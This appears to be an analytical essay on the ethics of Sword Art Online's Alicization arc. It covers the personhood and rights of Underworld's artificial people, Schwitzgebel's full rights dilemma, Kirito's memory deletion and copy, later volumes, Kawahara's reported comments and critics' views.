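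Schwitzgebel holds that ignorance is at most a partial excuse for mistreating an AI of "debatable personhood", meaning one that might reasonably be thought either a person or far short of one. But whether an AI fits this definition depends on what a given group of people know. Rath's staff knew how they had made Underworld's inhabitants and had little room to doubt that they were persons. The players had no reason to wonder whether they were, at least when they first logged in. The players deserve little or no blame for killing on that first day, and Critter and Miller deserve most of the rest. Those two also wronged the players by turning them into killers without their knowledge.

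The players' excuse weakens as they learn more. Martin mentions a Japanese player who deals with Underworld's inhabitants and becomes convinced that Underworld is special. The Americans had less chance to do this, because most of them couldn't understand the inhabitants, who begged for their lives in Japanese. Others had more warning: Martin recounts in *Sword Art Online novel 18* that Korean players drawn in by another raider begin to argue that he may be in the wrong. Anyone who heard that argument and kept killing without a second thought is more to blame than someone who had been logged in for an hour and heard nothing.

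Other players know what they are fighting for. Kirito's friend Lisbeth makes a speech to the players of another game, ALfheim Online, and many of them join the human army despite the risks, according to the anime's official site, *Sword Art Online: Alicization*. They have only her word that Underworld's people are real. If she were wrong, they would be risking something of their own for scripts, whereas the Americans' mistake kills people.

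### Alice meets the press

Alice escapes to the real world, and Rath gives her a robot body that looks just like her old one. Rinko now runs Rath, since Kikuoka has faked his death to avoid becoming the scapegoat for the raid. She holds a press conference to present Alice as the first true artificial intelligence. Alice wears a school uniform and tries to convince the public that she is no threat. Martin describes her as behaving like a diplomat, though her temper shows through the politeness.

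*Alice*, a post on the anime blog Random Curiosity, describes the reporters' questions as having a "sinister and corporate bend". Viewers commenting there recall Rinko talking about a future in which people and AIs live and work together and even marry. One commenter asks why anybody would build such expensive machines except as a labour force. That is a fair question to ask Rath, which did build them for a job, but having done so gives Rath no claim on what Alice does with her life.

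Bubbleblabber finds the reporters overdone and suspects that the scene exists to dismiss criticism of Alice. The scene does make her side of the argument too easy. Viewers have watched her think and grieve for dozens of episodes, but a reporter in that room sees a lifelike robot that talks well, presented by the organisation that built it, and can reasonably question whether she is a person. Her looks can't settle the question and may even mislead, since a goblin from the Dark Territory would have the same kind of mind but would probably win much less sympathy on that stage.

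The public therefore faces what Schwitzgebel calls the full rights dilemma. If people refuse full rights to Alice and the rest of Underworld and turn out to be wrong, Rath or the government would own 120,000 people and could kill them all by cutting the power, because the law by default treats a machine as property. Saying that they probably aren't conscious would be a weak defence. Schwitzgebel compares deleting an AI that has a 15 per cent chance of being a person to rolling a die when somebody nearby will be killed if it lands on one.

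If the public instead grants full rights to AIs that feel nothing, humans would be harmed. Rescuers would let five humans burn to save six robots. Switching off a dangerous system would be murder. AIs would also vote, and Underworld makes this problem worse. At 5,000 times normal speed, a child born there turns twenty in about 35 hours, so a politician who controlled the machine could quickly raise a new generation of voters.

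Schwitzgebel doesn't think giving AIs rights in proportion to the odds that they are persons would solve this. A 15 per cent vote would make them second-class citizens if they are persons, and would give power to things with no interests if they aren't. He and Garza would prefer that nobody create AIs whose moral status is unclear. Under their policy, Rath should have treated Underworld's people as persons from the first day, because it had no doubt about their status. The advice comes too late for everyone else, because Alice already exists and is speaking in public.

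The public can still grant some rights before others. Keeping Underworld running requires electricity and some maintenance, and a ban on copying its people or drafting them into an army would impose little burden except on the army. Voting rights could wait for better evidence. Schwitzgebel could fairly reply that this still leaves people who may be our equals without a say in their own future. But the public could give them the vote later, which it couldn't do if they had been deleted.

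Kikuoka expects acceptance to come slowly, and he is probably right. A delay could be harder on the people of Underworld than on people in the real world. If Rath ran Underworld at 5,000 times normal speed while parliament debated for ten years, its people would wait 50,000 years for an answer.

Alice gets tired of waiting much sooner. After a month in the real world, she feels that she is withering away, and she slips away from the scientific conferences and turns up at Kirito's house. According to Random Curiosity's *New World*, Kirito sees her as representing everyone in Underworld in the fight for their rights and carrying the hopes of the dead, including Eugeo. Nobody in Underworld elected her to this role, but she is the only person from there whom reporters can meet.

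## Underworld's people after the war, and what Kawahara has said

By the time Alice arrives at his house, Kirito has lived through 200 years of Underworld's history and remembers none of it. Near the end of the war, he stayed behind to make sure Alice escaped, and Asuna chose to stay with him. Underworld then sped up to five million times normal speed with both of them still inside. At that rate, Martin notes, nine and a half years pass in Underworld for every minute outside, so the 200 years took about 21 minutes.

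The raiders came close to killing everyone there. Miller planned to blow up the Ocean Turtle's reactor and left Critter to do it. Kayaba, who had survived in digital form, took over a robot body and prevented the explosion. Martin thinks this does not redeem Kayaba for the players he killed, because he acted for his own reasons. Only about a dozen people on the platform needed saving, so anyone who would forgive Kayaba because he saved more people than he killed has to count the people of Underworld.

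The speed-up cut Alice off from the people she had left in Underworld, though it didn't shorten anyone's life there. After its first ten minutes, 95 years had passed in Underworld, and nearly everyone she had known in Rulid would have died of old age. Her sister Selka chose to wait for her in Deep Freeze, the same suspension of life that Quinella had forced on her prisoners.

### The king's request

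Kirito and Asuna became Underworld's Star King and Star Queen. When Kirito wakes in the real world, he says wearily that they are done in Underworld and asks Rath to delete both their memories of the 200 years. The entertainment site CBR suggests that ruling had worn them out and that they could hardly have gone back to their old friends after two centuries. They may also have had little choice, since a fluctlight holds only about 150 years of memories. Martin thinks they could have avoided reaching that limit by spending some of the time frozen, as Selka did.

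Kirito had only about twenty years of memories before the speed-up, so the deletion removed up to nine-tenths of his memories. Forgetting a week doesn't end a person's existence, but whether a loss this large does depends on what makes someone the same person over time. John Locke held that a person extends back only as far as their memory does. By that test, the young man who leaves the machine never ruled anything, and the king no longer exists. On the view that a person is a living brain, Kirito survived and has merely forgotten a great deal.

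Kirito had already wept for the knight Alice, who had existed for only about eight years, because he expected her to vanish if the child Alice's memories came back. By the same reasoning, the deletion ended the king's existence. It left someone who shares the king's childhood, but restoring the child Alice would also have left a survivor, and that didn't comfort Kirito much.

The deletion differs from synthesis because Kirito asked for it. According to CBR, he and Asuna had discussed the need for it beforehand, so he knew what he was giving up. Quinella took memories from people who resisted or whom she had tricked, to make them obey her. If Kirito's mind really was full, he chose under pressure, but a patient who agrees to an operation because the alternative is worse still consents. Asuna's consent is a little less certain, because Kirito makes the request for both of them. The best evidence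 that she agreed is their earlier discussion.

Kirito's subjects also had a stake in his memories. Nobody in the real world knew them better than their king, and he asked Rath to destroy those memories while outsiders were deciding what to do with Underworld. He was entitled to give up his own past, but he could have left them some testimony first.

### What Rath owes the copy

The copy Higa makes can still give that testimony. He doesn't break down as the earlier copies of adults did, and Martin observes that his conversation with Higa runs well past the point at which they collapsed. He may have been better prepared, since the king and Asuna had discussed that someone might copy their experiences. But the king's expecting to be copied doesn't mean he agreed to it, and Higa could have asked for his consent.

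Rath can't put this right by deleting the copy, who remembers two centuries, has plans of his own, and has as strong a claim to go on living as the knight Alice had. He reveals hardly anything about those 200 years, and Higa has no more right to force the rest out of him than out of any other witness.

Bubbleblabber wonders whether the copy of Kirito will get a new body, as Alice did. He should at least be able to choose between that and going home, and have a say in how fast Rath runs him. A viewer commenting at Random Curiosity points out that he spent 200 years with Asuna and has now lost her. A new body wouldn't repair that, because the Asuna in the real world remembers none of those years. Copying her as well might have spared him this, but only by doing to her what Higa did to him.

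The copy of Kirito vows to defend Underworld and wants to contact Kayaba's copy. Rath has a duty to keep him alive and hear him out, but it doesn't have to help him ally with a mass murderer.

### Peace with the Dark Territory

Moon Cradle, the story in volumes 19 and 20, is set early in the 200 years. According to the Sword Art Online Wiki's *Sword Art Online 19*, the humans, goblins, orcs, ogres and giants have signed a peace treaty and opened their borders to trade and travel. After a rebellion in the four empires that make up the human realm, the new government has abolished the nobility, revised the Taboo Index and introduced an Underworld Fundamental Law. Kirito leads the governing council in practice.

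The change was also violent. According to Manga Bookshelf's *Sword Art Online, Vol. 20* (2020), readers learn in a quick flashback that the heroes have killed the emperors and high nobles. Those men were artificial fluctlights too, and their deaths were permanent. Killing them may have been justified to put down a revolt, but the story should have given the killings more than a flashback.

After the treaty, humans still have rich farms while the peoples of the Dark Territory live in a wasteland. Manga Bookshelf's *Sword Art Online, Vol. 19* (2020) explains that the land is unequal because the world was designed like a game, with those peoples as its villains. Rath could have avoided the shortage of farmland when it designed the soil. Kirito fears that this inequality will start another war, so he is building a flying machine, the Mechanical Dragon, that might carry the Dark Territory's peoples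 over the mountains to better land. By the end of the 200 years, according to Martin, Underworld has settled a second planet because the Dark Territory has so little farmland.

Meanwhile, someone kills a resident of Centoria, and suspicion falls on a visiting goblin. The council clears him because his right eye is intact. He had accepted a ban on murder when he crossed the border, and breaking it would have set off the same seal that burst Eugeo's eye. The council is admirably fair to a recent enemy, but it relies on a device for punishing disobedience, which a free society ought to want removed. Checking the eye also can't catch anyone who has found a gap in the rule, as Raios did at the academy, and someone in Underworld has committed murder despite the seal.

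In this case, the council treats a goblin as a suspect with a right to a fair decision, which shows how far the goblins' standing has risen. He has less protection back in the Dark Territory, where the Fundamental Law and the Taboo Index don't apply and the strong still rule.

### Unital Ring

The next arc, Unital Ring, begins in volume 21, a month after Alicization ends. Hundreds of virtual worlds merge into a single survival game. AnimeGeek's *After Sword Art Online* reports that human rights for AI are a large part of the arc's opening and that Alice leads the effort. That may overstate it, because Frogkun's *Thoughts So Far on Unital Ring, Sword Art Online's Newest Arc* (2019) describes most of the same volume as a relaxed adventure about saving a log house. Yui's position does improve, since she can now carry items and take part like any other player, according to Joseph Anderson's *Sword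 Art Online: Unital Ring Full Arc Review*. Her friends evidently don't think a mind has to come from a scanned baby to be one of them, since she began as a counselling program.

Underworld depends on the real world's electricity and hardware, and Martin calls its political position precarious. The copied Kirito wants to fight for its rights so that outsiders will keep it running. Kayaba's robot has tapped an undersea cable to connect Underworld to the outside, and Alice receives an address for it. Random Curiosity hopes that Underworld's people will be able to visit other virtual worlds and meet humans there, which would help their case. People find it harder to switch off someone they have met. But the last time the public had an easy way in, tens of thousands of players arrived and started killing. Before he left, Kirito warned Underworld's people that the gate's reopening would bring upheaval.

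In volume 24, Kikuoka's reappearance leads Kirito, Asuna and Alice back to Underworld, according to BookWalker. They meet descendants of Ronye and Tiese, and Eolyne, a commander with Eugeo's eyes and voice. Anderson's summary, which runs to volume 27, leaves the reason for the resemblance open. Whatever the reason, Eolyne isn't a replacement for Eugeo, and Kirito's grief gives him no claim on Eolyne.

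The danger now comes from inside Underworld as well. BookWalker's description of volume 25 warns of a war between worlds. In volume 26, Kirito goes to the planet Admina to investigate a threat while Selka and two others are still petrified in the cathedral, according to Headline's *Sword Art Online 26 (light novel)*. By volume 28, which came out in English in July 2025, Kirito is fighting a gunner named Istar and Alice an emperor named Agumar, according to Yen Press' *Sword Art Online 28 (light novel)*. Manga Bookshelf's *Sword Art Online, Vol. 28* (2025) criticizes Kawahara for trying to do too much with two plots, but it also distinguishes Underworld's battles, which can kill people, from the game's, which only log players out.

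The newest volume is the 29th. Washinmura's *"Sword Art Online 29" Novel to be Released on April 10!* (2026) gives April 10 as its Japanese release date, and SF Encyclopedia still listed 29 volumes in late June 2026. Anderson mentions no law or agreement in the volumes he covers that settles the rights of Underworld's people.

### What Kawahara has said

Kawahara's reported comments on Underworld are mostly about the plot. According to Martin, he says in the afterword to volume 18 that he originally intended the story to end there, and that he means to think about what the arc means to its main characters. In the afterword to volume 20, he admits that he left most of Moon Cradle's plot threads unresolved. In the afterword to volume 24, which appeared in English in May 2022, he promises that Underworld and Unital Ring will connect.

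In early 2019, Kawahara discussed his writing on the Japanese site Dengeki Online with the manga artist Nio Nakatani and Ai Kayano, who voices Alice. This was soon after the Alicization anime's assault episode and his apology for it the previous December. Kim Morrissy, in *Sword Art Online Author Reki Kawahara Says Female Characters Should Not Be ...*, reports that he wants the women in the series to have lives apart from Kirito. Morrissy reports nothing from him about the rights of artificial minds. AnimeGeek's remark about AI rights, in an article on the same conversation, is the site's reading of the novel, not a statement by Kawahara.

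Famitsu's *『SAO』原作者・川原礫×二見鷹介×渋谷ハル鼎談掲載* (2026) announces a discussion among Kawahara, a game developer and a streamer in the magazine's 30 July 2026 issue. The discussion is about *Echoes of Aincrad*, a game set in the world of the first arc, and the announcement doesn't mention Underworld.

SF Encyclopedia also reports that Kawahara set out to portray online gaming positively instead of as a social illness. That helps explain why people can live well in his virtual worlds, but it doesn't show what he thinks we owe simulated people. He doesn't say in any of these reported comments whether artificial minds should have legal rights, or whether Higa was wrong to copy Kirito. Kawahara's characters Asuna and Kikuoka disagree about the people of Underworld, so we can't assume that either one speaks for him.

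### The critics

Martin, one of the story's warmest defenders, calls Alice's arrival in the real world probably his favourite part of the arc, because the whole series had been leading up to the emergence of a new form of life and its consequences. Random Curiosity credits Kawahara with "serious foresight" about whether AI can count as human, a question it described in 2020 as increasingly relevant to modern society. The comparison with real AI fits the public's reaction to Alice better than it fits Alice herself, since no actual AI comes from a scan of a baby's soul.

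Bubbleblabber's reviewer is much less impressed. He says that AI raises many ethical questions and that the series doesn't really tackle any of them, "at least not with a degree of subtlety or tact", though he gives it credit for trying. His criticism is fair to the press conference but too harsh on the arc as a whole. Kirito's dilemma over the two Alices is a hard case, and Kawahara gives readers reason to take both claims seriously.

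The treatment of women is harder to defend. SF Encyclopedia grants that Alicization won back some critics as Kawahara's writing matured, but objects that the series keeps using female suffering, often the threat of rape, to motivate its male hero. The assault on Ronye and Tiese, for example, serves mainly to push Eugeo into breaking the law. In Richard Eisenbeis's interview *Sword Art Online Director Manabu Ono and Character Designer Shingo Adachi*, Ono, who directed the anime, defended the scene as a clash of beliefs in which the attackers had their own convictions. But the two girls had convictions too, and the scene soon reduces the girls to Eugeo's reason for acting. Kawahara has said that he would rather not use rape this way now.

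Martin makes the related complaint that Alice's role in volume 18 is "frustratingly limited" and that hardly anyone except Kirito does anything major. This is a serious flaw in a story about whether Underworld's people count in their own right, because an outsider keeps deciding their future, first as their champion and then as their king. Moon Cradle does somewhat better by following Ronye, who investigates the murder with Kirito and later finds the conspirators' hideout with Tiese. Manga Bookshelf notes that even there, Ronye and Tiese do most of the work but still need Kirito to finish it.
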